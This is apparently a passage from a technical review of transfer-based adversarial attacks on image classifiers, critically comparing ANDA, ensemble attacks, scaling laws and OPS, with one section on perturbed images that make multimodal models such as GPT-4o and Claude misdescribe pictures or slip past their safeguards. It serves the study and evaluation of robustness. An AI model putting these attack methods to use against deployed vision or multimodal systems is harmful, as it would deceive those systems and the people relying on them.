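| Inception-ResNet v2 | Six CNNs | 72.8 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Seven defences | 38.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Four transformers | 32.1 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
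| Inception v3 | Six CNNs | 65.3 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Inception v3 | Seven defences | 28.6 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| VGG-19 | Six CNNs | 54.9 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| VGG-19 | Seven defences | 19.2 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| VGG-19 | Four transformers | 19.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

ANDA and VMI-FGSM differ mainly in where they compute their gradients. ANDA uses copies of the image shifted by up to 45 pixels, while VMI-FGSM uses points with random noise added. ANDA's lead does not come from extra computation, since it computes 250 gradients to VMI-FGSM's 210, a much closer match than in most comparisons in this literature. In a timing test, ANDA took 2.0 seconds and VMI-FGSM took 2.6, but ANDA needed 7.2 GB of memory to VMI-FGSM's 5.1 GB. Storing $D$ takes about 0.27 GB per image at ordinary precision.

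MultiANDA computes 1,250 gradients, with its runs spread over five graphics processors. It uses five times as much computation as ANDA and gains 0.6 to 2.7 points over it on ordinary CNNs and 3.7 to 8.2 on the defences. The natural control would be a single ANDA run with about 1,250 gradients, for instance on an 11 by 11 grid of shifts. The published tests don't include such a run, as they stop at 49 shifts per step.

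Individual examples from ANDA and MultiANDA also transfer to more models. Of the 1,000 examples each method crafted on ResNet-50, 840 from ANDA and 863 from MultiANDA fooled all six unseen CNNs, compared with 517 from VMI-FGSM. All seven defences failed on 15% of ANDA's examples, 25% of MultiANDA's and 5% of VMI-FGSM's.

The results are less impressive on ViT-L/16, the largest transformer. The three attacks scored 23.2%, 28.4% and 30.5% from ResNet-50. ANDA did slightly worse than VMI-FGSM from Inception-ResNet v2, at 28.4% against 29.0%, and MultiANDA reached 30.8%. The scores from VGG-19 were 14.7%, 14.9% and 14.8%, a difference of one or two photographs. Much of the VGG-19 scores may be clean error, although Fang's group gave a clean error rate only for CLIP. The distribution of perturbations comes entirely from VGG-19's gradients, so it cannot contain a direction to which VGG-19 doesn't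 respond.

Other attacks sometimes did as well or better. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FIA, which disrupts the middle-layer features that matter most to the surrogate's answer, averaged 80% on the six CNNs, between ANDA's 78.0% and MultiANDA's 80.7%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TIM averaged 25.7% on the defences and TAIG, an attack based on integrated gradients, averaged 28.0%. Both beat MultiANDA's 22.5%.

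Against randomized smoothing, MultiANDA did slightly worse than ANDA from all four surrogates (49.3% against 50.1% from ResNet-50, for example). Averaging the runs shortens the perturbation, which may be the cause. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over copies of the image with heavy Gaussian noise, and a smaller perturbation is less likely to change the vote.

### Giving the baseline some transformations too

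If ANDA is strong because it shifts the image, VMI-FGSM should perform about as well when it also transforms the image. Fang and colleagues ran a close version of this experiment, combining each attack with random resizing, blurred gradients and rescaled copies (DIM, TIM and SIM together).

| Surrogate and targets | VMI-FGSM (%) | ANDA (%) | VMI-FGSM, transformations added (%) | ANDA, transformations added (%) |
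|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, six CNNs | 79.8 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-50, seven defences | 38.7 | 58.7 | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| VGG-19, six CNNs | 54.9 | 66.1 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
| VGG-19, seven defences | 19.2 | 18.8 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ANDA's lead falls from 15 points to between 4 and 5 on the CNNs and from 20 to 6 on the defences. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the lead disappears. Adding the transformations to ANDA does not improve its results on CNNs when ResNet-50 is the surrogate, presumably because its shifts already provide the same benefit there. Its success rate is also already close to the maximum. On the defences, VMI-FGSM with transformations beats even plain MultiANDA, with a success rate of 79.8% against 66.2%.

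The group instead argued that the estimated posterior produces better examples than data augmentation alone, because ANDA and MultiANDA kept an average lead of about 3.5 points with the transformations added. The lead holds for three of the four surrogates, but it was measured on the single-example output, which ignores the covariance. It could come from the large shifts, the unnormalised sum of gradients, or ANDA's use of a plain average where VMI-FGSM uses a correction term.

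### What the ablations remove

Most of the supplement's ablations use Inception v3 as the surrogate. Removing the shifts, so that each step uses one gradient of the unshifted image, lowered success sharply on all seven targets tested. Success generally rose as the number of shifts went from 4 to 49. Larger shifts helped up to a point, but success dropped steeply beyond 0.5 on the group's scale, in one test even on the surrogate.

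Another ablation, labeled "effect of perturbation distribution", compares ANDA with a version that discards earlier gradients and uses only the current step's average over the 25 shifts. Keeping the earlier gradients helped on every target. But a running sum of past gradients is momentum, which had been standard since MI-FGSM. Neither version uses $\Sigma$, so the experiment doesn't test anything about the distribution beyond its mean.

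The most informative result is a brief comparison in which Fang and colleagues replaced the shifts with other ways of varying the image. Adding rescaled copies stopped helping after five, and uniform noise, Gaussian noise and randomly switched-off pixels brought only modest gains. The borrowed theory needs the noise only so that the process can settle into a Gaussian. Random pixel noise should therefore work at least as well as a fixed grid of shifts, and arguably better, since it is actually random. It worked less well, which suggests that shifts help for another reason. A picture moved by 20 pixels still shows the same object, and a gradient averaged over such copies favours changes that work wherever the object is. Gubri's group had a similar result with weights, where variation between real networks helped but random noise in the gradient did not.

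Running ANDA for longer would also test the theory, since more steps should bring the process closer to its limiting distribution. The group tried 20, 50 and 100 steps, but also raised the perturbation budget from 0.03 to 0.05 and 0.1 of the pixel range to match another attack's settings. The results were uneven. For instance, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 82.8% of the time with 20 steps and the smallest budget, but 78.5% with 50 steps and the middle budget. Because both settings changed together, these runs don't isolate the effect of the extra steps.

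### Sampling twenty examples

Only one published experiment uses the covariance. For each photograph, Fang and colleagues drew 20 examples from ANDA's Gaussian and 20 from MultiANDA's, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and compared their success rates with that of the single example. The rates were close on nearly all the targets, including the defences. They concluded that the Gaussian approximates the distribution of good perturbations well and that the samples could be useful for adversarial training.

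The result would be impressive if the samples were far apart, but they share nine of ten steps, so almost any choice of last step should give similar success. A sample's $z$ is also noisier than the mean, because $\Sigma$ describes the spread of individual gradients, not the much smaller uncertainty of their average. Where the mean at a pixel is a fifth of the standard deviation, a draw has the same sign as the mean only 58% of the time. The last step is therefore nearly random at that pixel, and the examples may work despite it.

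A simple control would show how much the Gaussian contributes. It would stop the attack at $x_{T-1}$ and take the last step with random signs, or with a Gaussian with the same variance at each pixel but no correlations between pixels. If those samples transferred as well as ANDA's, the covariance would add nothing to transfer. A stricter test would draw $z$ at every step from the Gaussian fitted so far, which would let the samples diverge over many steps.

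These samples would help adversarial training only if a network learns more from 20 of them than from one. Fang's group did not train a network on them. They also did not report how often at least one of the 20 succeeds where the single example fails, which would show whether the extra samples add anything. The cosine similarity between the perturbations is likely to exceed 0.96, so the 20 together probably don't succeed much more often than one example does.

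## 2024 to 2026: theory and very large ensembles

ANDA gets all its variety from one surrogate. Other researchers have attacked dozens of networks together, whereas most ensemble attacks use about four. Adding surrogates clearly helps, but it is less clear why, or how large the gains can get. Theorists have tried to answer these questions by comparing one surrogate with one target, and by treating the surrogates as a random sample from a population of networks.

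### Why perpendicular gradients can still allow transfer

On ImageNet, the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, yet examples transfer between them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, explained how both can be true. They call a network $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two inputs. For a target network $g$, a chosen class $y^*$ and a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, smoothness gives

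$$L_g(x+\delta,y^*)\;\ge\;L_g(x,y^*)+\nabla L_g(x,y^*)\cdot\delta-\tfrac12\beta\epsilon^2 .$$

If $\delta$ follows a surrogate's gradient and that gradient is perpendicular to the target's, the middle term is zero. The loss for the attacker's class can then fall by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. This limit is very small in a smooth network, but in a sharply curved one the fall may be enough to change the prediction. Perpendicular gradients therefore rule out transfer only if the networks are also smooth.

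The same paper bounds the probability of targeted transfer from a surrogate $f$ to $g$, which requires both networks to classify the clean image correctly and to give $y^*$ for the altered one. Let $a$ be the share of images on which the attack fails on $f$ itself, $e_f$ and $e_g$ the clean error rates, and $S_{\min}$ the smallest cosine between the two gradients for any image and label. Then

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge(1-a)-(e_f+e_g)-\frac{\epsilon(1+a)+c_f(1-a)}{c_g+\epsilon}-\frac{\epsilon(1-a)}{c_g+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} .$$

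The constants $c_f$ and $c_g$ compare the loss after the attack with the loss for $y^*$ before it, divided by the size of the gradient:

$$c_f=\max_x\frac{\min_k L_f(x+\delta,k)-L_f(x,y^*)+\beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla L_f(x,y^*)\|_2},\qquad c_g=\min_x\frac{\min_k L_g(x+\delta,k)-L_g(x,y^*)-\beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla L_g(x,y^*)\|_2}.$$

The guarantee rises with the similarity of the gradients, but it is vacuous for real networks. Smoothness means that $c_f$ is at least $-\epsilon$, and in practice $c_g$ is at most zero because a clean image gives a wrong class a high loss. With the most favourable values of both, the guarantee is at most $(1-a)\big(1-\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}\big)$, which is positive only if $S_{\min}$ exceeds one half. Researchers have measured average gradient cosines of 0.006 to 0.04 on ImageNet, and $S_{\min}$ is a minimum over all images, so it must be lower still.

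There is also an upper bound. Let $\bar L_f$ and $\bar L_g$ be the networks' average losses on clean data, $B$ the largest size of either gradient, $S_{\max}$ the largest cosine, and $L_{\min}$ the smallest loss that either network gives the chosen class on a clean image. Then

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\bar L_f+\bar L_g}{L_{\min}-\epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}\Big)-\beta\epsilon^2},$$

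provided the denominator is positive. Going from identical gradients to perpendicular ones changes the factor after $\epsilon B$ only from 2 to 1.71. With perpendicular gradients, the condition also requires $\epsilon B$ to be less than 59% of $L_{\min}$, so the bound does not cover attacks strong enough to bring the chosen class's loss close to zero.

The experiments show the value of smoothness more clearly than the bounds do. Yang, Li and their co-authors trained small ensembles on CIFAR-10 as a defence. When they penalised only the similarity of the members' gradients, a 50-step attack with access to the weights and a perturbation limit of about 2.6 on the 255 scale reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0.0%. Adding a penalty on each member's largest nearby gradient raised this to 50.5%. That test did not measure transfer, and the added penalty probably made each network more robust individually,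 much as adversarial training does. However, GAL, an earlier defence that also trains for dissimilar gradients, left transfer between its members high. In a transfer test with a limit of about 15, the smoothed ensemble kept more than 25% accuracy, while every competing ensemble fell below 6%.

### Transfer as a sampling problem

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, made the old analogy with training and test data precise. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss of an altered image $x$ over a whole population of networks, and $L_E(x)$ its average over the $N$ surrogates. The attacker wants the image $x^*$ that maximises $L_P$ within the budget but can only find the image $\hat x$ that maximises $L_E$. The transferability error is what the attacker loses by this:

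$$\text{TE}=L_P(x^*)-L_P(\hat x).$$

Adding and subtracting the surrogate losses gives

$$\text{TE}=\big[L_P(x^*)-L_E(x^*)\big]+\big[L_E(x^*)-L_E(\hat x)\big]+\big[L_E(\hat x)-L_P(\hat x)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since $\hat x$ maximises $L_E$. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ over all allowed images. This argument applies only if the attack maximises $L_E$ exactly, which a ten-step attack does not do.

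Yao's group then split the population loss into two parts. For two-class networks with outputs $f_\theta(x)$, labels of $\pm1$ and squared error,

$$L_P(x)=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[f_\theta(x)]-y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta[f_\theta(x)]}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

From this they advise choosing surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The identity is correct, but the advice does not follow from it. The variance measures how much the networks in the population disagree about one finished example, and the choice of surrogates affects it only by changing that example. Higher variance can also mean that the attack fools fewer networks. Suppose the correct label is 1 and the population has two networks. If both output $-0.5$, the attack fools both and the average loss is 2.25. If they output 1 and $-2$, the mean output is the same and the average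 loss doubles to 4.5, but the attack fools only one of them.

A version of the identity for cross-entropy allows a test against older results. It uses the geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, which is exactly what softmax gives for their averaged logits. Calling that distribution $\bar p$,

$$\frac1N\sum_i L_i=L_{\text{logit}}+\frac1N\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_i).$$

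Attacking averaged losses thus maximises vulnerability plus diversity, while attacking averaged logits maximises only vulnerability. Leaving out the diversity term helped in Dong's untargeted experiments, where averaged logits did better than averaged losses on every held-out network.

### What the bound requires

To bound the gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$, Yao and his co-authors adapted Rademacher complexity, a standard tool for studying overfitting. Flip a coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each surrogate, then look for one image with a high loss on the networks that came up $+1$ and a low loss on the rest:

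$$\mathcal R_N=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_x\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,L(f_i(x),y)\Big].$$

If such an image exists for almost any pattern of coin flips, an attack can do well on the surrogates by exploiting their quirks. For independent surrogates and losses between 0 and $b$, the bound holds with probability at least $1-q$:

$$\text{TE}\le4\mathcal R_N+b\sqrt{\frac{36}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt2}{q}} .$$

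Both terms shrink as $N$ grows. But at $N=64$ and $q=0.05$, the square root is 1.63, so the bound is at least $1.63b$, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed $b$. Even if $\mathcal R_N$ were zero, the ensemble would need at least 171 networks for the bound to fall below $b$.

$\mathcal R_N$ is far from zero in the available estimate. For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, Yao's group bounded it by

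$$\mathcal R_N\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{2l\ln2}+1\big)\,B\,W}{\sqrt N},$$

where $B$ now limits the length of the input and $W$ multiplies together the largest weight norm in each layer. Sixteen layers with norms of 9 already make $W$ about $2\times10^{15}$, so $N$ would have to pass $10^{30}$ for the estimate to be useful.

Real surrogates are not independent either, since most were trained on the same photographs. The general theorem accounts for this with an extra term that grows with their dependence. In the paper's worked example, $m$ core networks determine the behaviour of the whole ensemble, and each has $t$ possible settings of its weights. The extra term under the root is then $18b^2m\ln t/N$. A ResNet-50 with 25.6 million 32-bit weights has $\ln t\approx5.7\times10^8$, so bringing this term below $b^2$ would take more than ten billion surrogates for each core network. Yao's group took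 the shrinking bound as support for using more surrogates, and for making them simpler and more varied. A bound this loose is compatible with that advice but cannot show that the actual error falls. It also assumes that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates, so it does not cover the hard case of attacking a transformer with CNN surrogates.

### Tests with 54 small networks

The experiments used 54 surrogates, made by training six small designs with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay. Half were fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers, and half were CNNs with one to three convolutional layers. Yao's group attacked the surrogates with MI-FGSM and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a ResNet-18, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

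Attack success rose as the ensemble grew to 18 networks. On CIFAR-10, however, the variance sometimes fell as success rose, and it was about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability term. When the researchers followed single attacks over 20 steps, the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. They concluded that vulnerability dominates. Diversity as they defined it therefore explains almost none of the gain from adding networks. Using different surrogates may still help by cancelling the parts of their gradients specific to each network, which the variance of final predictions does not measure.

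This also bears on a dispute that Yao's group describes. Ghost networks, MBA and SMER are designed to use surrogates that differ, while SVRE and AdaEA suppress differences between surrogates' gradients. Yao's group attributes the disagreement to a trade-off between vulnerability and diversity. A simpler reading is that the two approaches apply to different stages of the attack. An attacker can choose very different networks and then look for a perturbation on which their gradients agree.

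Simpler surrogates did help a little. Accuracy under attack, where lower means a stronger attack, averaged 92.1% with the tightest cap on the norm of each weight vector, 77.9% with a moderate cap and 80.5% with the loosest. On ImageNet, the group fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that reduced their weight norms. MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 37.3% to 39.0% on ViT-B/16 and from 66.0% to 68.9% on ResNet-50. The baseline was the original networks, not networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so extra training may account for the gain, as it did for much of LGV's. With the original surrogates, SIA, an attack that transforms the image, reached 75.9% on ViT-B/16 and 97.2% on ResNet-50.

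### From one surrogate to 64

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Liu and Chen of the 2016 ensemble experiment, tested ensembles of many more networks of ordinary size. They collected 64 public ImageNet classifiers and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The seven targets included Swin transformers and two modern CNN designs, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The attack was targeted and used 100 photographs, a budget of 8 and five chosen categories (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

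They ran 40 steps of SSA-CWA, which randomly changes the image's frequency content while using CWA to search for a maximum that the surrogates share. The following comparison shows what the random changes add, though they did not state its ensemble size.

| Target model | Car, CWA with momentum (%) | Car, SSA-CWA (%) | Ship, CWA with momentum (%) | Ship, SSA-CWA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin v2 | 44 | 65 | 36 | 62 |
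| ConvNeXt | 52 | 58 | 53 | 62 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 69 | 79 | 66 | 77 |

These are high rates for targeted transfer. The ensembles of 2016 reached at most 46%, with perturbations nearly four times as large.

Success rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the ensemble size, and Liu and colleagues fitted

$$\text{ASR}=\alpha\log N+C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a slope and not a step size. They concluded that $\alpha$ depends only on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varies with the settings and the chosen class. Success rose in a similar way in untargeted attacks with a budget of 2, which they kept tiny because larger budgets soon brought success to 100%.

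A logarithmic law cannot hold forever, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with one surrogate and 70% with 64. It gains 10 percentage points per doubling, so at that rate it would reach 100% at 512 surrogates. The curve must flatten by then, but the data are too coarse to show where. The fits typically miss by 5 to 6 points (their mean squared errors, averaged over targets, are between 0.0023 and 0.0040), and sampling error on 100 photographs is about 5 points when the success rate is near 50%.

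Curves that level off can also look straight over this range. With the cosine of 0.02 measured between real gradients, the earlier averaging calculation gives a gain of 0.14 for one surrogate and 0.75 for 64, with a limit of 1. A straight line in $\log N$ differs from that curve by only about 0.03 over the seven ensemble sizes. A gain in loss is not a success rate, but simple averaging could produce a pattern much like the one in the study. The researchers also describe the loss as falling exponentially with $N$. But on a straight line against $\log N$, each further equal improvement requires twice as many networks, so $N$ must grow exponentially for the loss to fall steadily.

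### Number, variety and computation

The ensembles became more varied as they grew. Of the 64 surrogates in the published list, 53 are CNNs and 11 use attention wholly or in part. The chance of including at least one of those 11 is 17% for a single randomly chosen surrogate, 54% for an ensemble of four, 80% for eight, and 97% for 16. Some of the early rise on the Swin targets may therefore come from including attention-based networks rather than from using more networks. A cleaner test would fix the proportions of CNNs and transformers and vary only the ensemble size.

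The pool also contains many similar architectures, including eight RegNets, seven VGGs and six EfficientNets. If the seven VGGs share most of their peculiarities, averaging all seven removes little more error than averaging two. The useful number of surrogates is then well below 64, and adding new architectures might raise success faster than the fitted line predicts.

The attack on 64 networks also computes 64 times as many gradients as the attack on one, so the extra computation could explain part of the gain. Yang and colleagues controlled for this in their selective ensemble attack. With the number of gradients fixed, using about 18 different networks instead of four raised untargeted success by 16 points. At least some of the benefit of a large pool must therefore come from the networks themselves.

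Liu's group used the same undefended surrogates to attack defended models. Enlarging the ensemble raised success by more than 70% against the denoising filter that had won the 2017 competition, more than 30% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, and more than 20% against adversarially trained networks. These figures appear to be percentage points. The attack was targeted, so the models' ordinary errors on clean images cannot explain the increases. But both adversarially trained targets had learned from one-step adversarial examples, a method already known to be weak, so the results don't show that large ensembles defeat networks trained on multi-step attacks.

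### A theorem that predicts too much loss

Liu's group motivated the study with a theorem about sampling. Let $x^*$ minimise the population's average targeted loss, let $\hat x$ minimise the average over $N$ independently drawn surrogates, and suppose $\hat x$ approaches $x^*$ as $N$ grows. With $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at $x^*$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the networks' gradients there,

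$$\sqrt N(\hat x-x^*)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\,H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}).$$

The proof is short. The surrogates' average gradient is zero at $\hat x$. Expanding it around $x^*$ shows that $\hat x-x^*$ is about $-H^{-1}$ times the average gradient at $x^*$, which the central limit theorem makes roughly Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Putting this into the quadratic approximation of the loss gives an expected excess of

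$$\mathbb E[L_P(\hat x)-L_P(x^*)]\approx\frac{1}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma).$$

For cross-entropy, the paper also sets $\Sigma=H$. The trace then equals $D$, the number of pixel values, and the excess loss becomes $D/(2N)$. A 224 by 224 image in three colours has $D=150{,}528$, so the predicted excess with 64 surrogates is 1,176, while the losses in the study range from about 0 to 10. Bringing the prediction below 1 would take more than 75,000 networks, so the formula cannot explain why an ensemble of 64 succeeds.

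The step $\Sigma=H$ is also wrong in general. It comes from a familiar identity in statistics. For a probability $p$ that depends on $x$,

$$\nabla^2(-\log p)=\nabla\log p\,(\nabla\log p)^\top-\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}.$$

If the labels are random and follow the probabilities $p$, the last term averages to zero because the probabilities of all labels sum to 1. In an attack, the label is fixed at $y^*$ and the network is random instead, so the term need not average to zero. For example, if every network in the population were identical, their gradients would not vary and $\Sigma$ would be zero, but $H$ would not. One surrogate would be enough, yet the formula would still predict an excess of $D/2$.

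A less extreme case shows the size of the error. Let $x$ be a single number, and suppose half the networks give the target class a probability of $s(c+x)$ and the other half give it $s(c-x)$, where $s$ is the logistic function. The average loss is lowest at $x=0$, where all the networks give the same probability, $p=s(c)$. At that point, $\Sigma=(1-p)^2$ and $H=p(1-p)$, which are equal only when $p=0.5$. When $p=0.9$, the true excess loss is one ninth of the formula's value.

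This objection does not apply to the weaker result with $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$, but that result's assumptions fit these attacks poorly. Like the argument for CWA, the proof requires a gradient of zero at the solution, which an attack limited by its budget may not reach. The theorem also predicts the wrong curve, because an excess proportional to $1/N$ falls 32 times as much between one surrogate and two as between 32 and 64, whereas in the fitted law every doubling has the same effect on success. Liu and colleagues accept that public ImageNet models are not independent draws and that the theorem does not directly explain their measurements.

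### Do gradients cancel in large ensembles?

Liu's group reported a new problem with plain averaging. They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 networks and found that the average gradient at the end shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They concluded that conflict between the surrogates had stopped the optimisation completely. The gradients did not cancel in this way with CWA. Zou and colleagues likewise blame widely differing gradient directions for poor transfer between CNNs and transformers.

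The shrinkage alone does not show that the attack has halted. The average of $N$ perpendicular gradients of equal length is $1/\sqrt N$ as long as each, so 30 unrelated networks would shrink the average to 18% of that length even if the attack were working well. Because MI-FGSM normalises each gradient and steps by its sign, a very small average moves the image as far as a large one. The average gradient also becomes small when the attack has nearly reached the best point for the ensemble.

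MI-FGSM's success kept rising with $N$ in the study, though it stayed below that of SVRE and CWA and did not follow the straight line. Yang's group also found that plain averaging with momentum did far better when every step used all 20 of its CNN surrogates than when it used a fixed four. Those attacks were untargeted and used a budget of 16, which is an easier task. The safest conclusion is that cancellation makes plain averaging less efficient in targeted attacks with large ensembles, because the sign at many pixels then depends on the small values left after gradients cancel. Showing that gradient conflict causes this would require measuring the cosine between the ensemble's gradient and the gradients of unseen networks as $N$ grows.

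### Models that describe images

Multimodal models take images and text and answer in words. Liu's group first tested adversarial examples made on image classifiers against three small open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. Success again rose with ensemble size, but it was lower than on classifiers and varied widely between models and chosen categories.

They then replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP image encoders and tested nine multimodal models, six of them commercial. With a budget of 16, GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object in 99% of its descriptions for cats, 97% for birds, 91% for ships, 89% for deer and 52% for cars. The headline figure of more than 90% holds for three of these five categories. The average is 86%, and it falls to 47% at a budget of 8. A GPT model judged whether each description mentioned the object. The group gave no rate for unaltered photographs,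 some of which may already have contained a car or a bird, so it is unclear how many of these mentions the attack caused.

Newer models can still be made to misdescribe images in this way. In the usual test, researchers pair each source image with a target image, alter the source slightly, and check whether the model's description matches the target. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests one such attack on open and closed models and reports that it consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks. The attack combines several surrogate encoders with random changes of brightness and colour and a finer matching of image regions, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the ensemble. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing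 and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7 for a different attack.

Such rates depend heavily on how closely a description must match before it counts. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results that count only descriptions with a similarity score of at least 0.9. Under this rule, its attack succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.4, 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.3%, 3.0% and 1.1% for an older attack. The newer attack's average similarity score was between 0.41 and 0.61 on these models, so it moved many descriptions towards the target image without producing a close match. Much the same behaviour may therefore give a success rate near 70% under one scoring rule and near 10% under another.

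Attacks that change what a model recognizes in an image also transfer more easily than attacks with some other goals. For example, researchers have often found that images designed to bypass one vision-language model's safeguards fail on others.

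## 2023 to 2026: the methods compared under common conditions

Researchers who propose a transfer attack usually measure its success rate themselves, and they also choose the surrogates, the targets and the settings of the rival methods. Shared benchmarks fix some of these choices. One early comparison of 23 attacks against nine defences on ImageNet found that transfer depends heavily on the setting, and that attacks with the same budget differ greatly in how visible their changes are. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) compared ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks did not carry over to the harder settings, and refining the examples with queries to the target helped little or not at all.

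The widest comparison is the February 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, who ran over a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with $\epsilon=16$. Untargeted attacks took ten steps and targeted ones 300. The targets included four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). They also included five defences: an adversarially trained network, the denoising filter that won the 2017 competition (HGD), randomized smoothing, NRP (a network trained to clean perturbed images) and the diffusion-based cleaner DiffPure.

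The survey's overall averages are hard to use because they include the surrogates. For an attack that uses four CNNs as surrogates, the average includes four scores near 100% that don't measure transfer. The transformers are a better test of transfer, since none of the attacks in the next two tables used one as a surrogate. The first table gives averages over the four transformers and the five defences for attacks that used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate. The gradient counts are derived from the settings in the original papers because the survey doesn't report them.

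| Attack on ResNet-50 | Gradients per image | Four transformers (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| DIM (random resizing) | 10 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| ANDA | 250 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| PGN | 400 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| MEF | 200 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| OPS | depends on the setting | 94.8 | 82.0 |

Random resizing nearly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate on transformers without requiring extra gradients. VMI-FGSM scored only 6 points higher than MI-FGSM with random resizing, though it computed 21 times as many gradients. Still, 14 of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the survey lists after VMI-FGSM scored lower than it did on the transformers. Several of these, such as AI-FGTM, compute only one gradient per step, so the ranking partly reflects differences in computation.

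ANDA again beat VMI-FGSM in this independent test, by 13 points. But it tied with GAA for sixth among the gradient-based attacks, and MEF beat it by more than 20 points while computing fewer gradients. The survey gives one success rate per attack and leaves out MultiANDA, so it doesn't show whether drawing many examples from ANDA's Gaussian is worthwhile.

MEF's 14-point lead over PGN contrasts with an earlier result from Zhang's group, which found MEF clearly behind PGN when it tested examples made on Inception v3 against Inception v4. The two comparisons used different surrogates and targets, and possibly different implementations, so it is unclear which attack transfers better.

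### OPS: sampling transformations and noise together

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed OPS, which had the highest average in the survey. OPS averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, as DIM and SIM do, and adds random noise before each transformation, as Wu's attack did. In the general formula for averaging attacks, OPS varies $\tau$ and $u$ together and keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed.

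The transformations come from a basic set that includes common data augmentations, random resizing and changes of scale. OPS also chains them, applying several in a row. There are many more long chains than short ones, so it draws equal numbers from each chosen length to keep the long ones from crowding out the rest. It draws the noise uniformly from ranges of several widths. At each step, OPS takes $a$ noise offsets $u_i$ and, for each of them, $b$ transformations $\tau_{ij}$, and computes

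$$\bar g_t=\frac{1}{ab+1}\Big[\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{a}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\nabla_x L\big(f(\tau_{ij}(x_t+u_i)),y\big)\Big].$$

The rest of the method is MI-FGSM with $\bar g_t$ as the gradient. The full attack computes $T(ab+1)$ gradients, which is 1,010 for ten steps with $a=b=10$ and 9,010 with $a=b=30$.

Guo and colleagues plotted success on ViT for a range of settings, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The five highest rates, which appear to belong to $a=b=10$, 15, 20, 25 and 30, are 71.2%, 74.6%, 75.3%, 75.0% and 76.3%. If so, going from 10 to 30 raised success by 5 points and took nine times the computation. The survey refers readers to its accompanying code for the setting it used. OPS may well have used several times the computation of MEF or ANDA, which would explain part of its 13-point lead over MEF.

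Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*. They argue for comparing such attacks at an equal number of transformed copies per step, and report that OPS does about as well as other methods when that number is low, which they attribute to the few combinations that so few copies can cover. They were promoting a rival attack, which cuts the image into blocks and stretches or shrinks each one, but their rule is sound regardless. The missing experiment is the reverse, giving random resizing or MEF a thousand gradients to see how close it comes to OPS.

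Guo's group justified OPS with a theory about the space of all classifiers. Let $F(h)$ be the average loss of a classifier $h$ on clean images. They define the distance between two classifiers as

$$d(h_1,h_2)=|F(h_1)-F(h_2)| .$$

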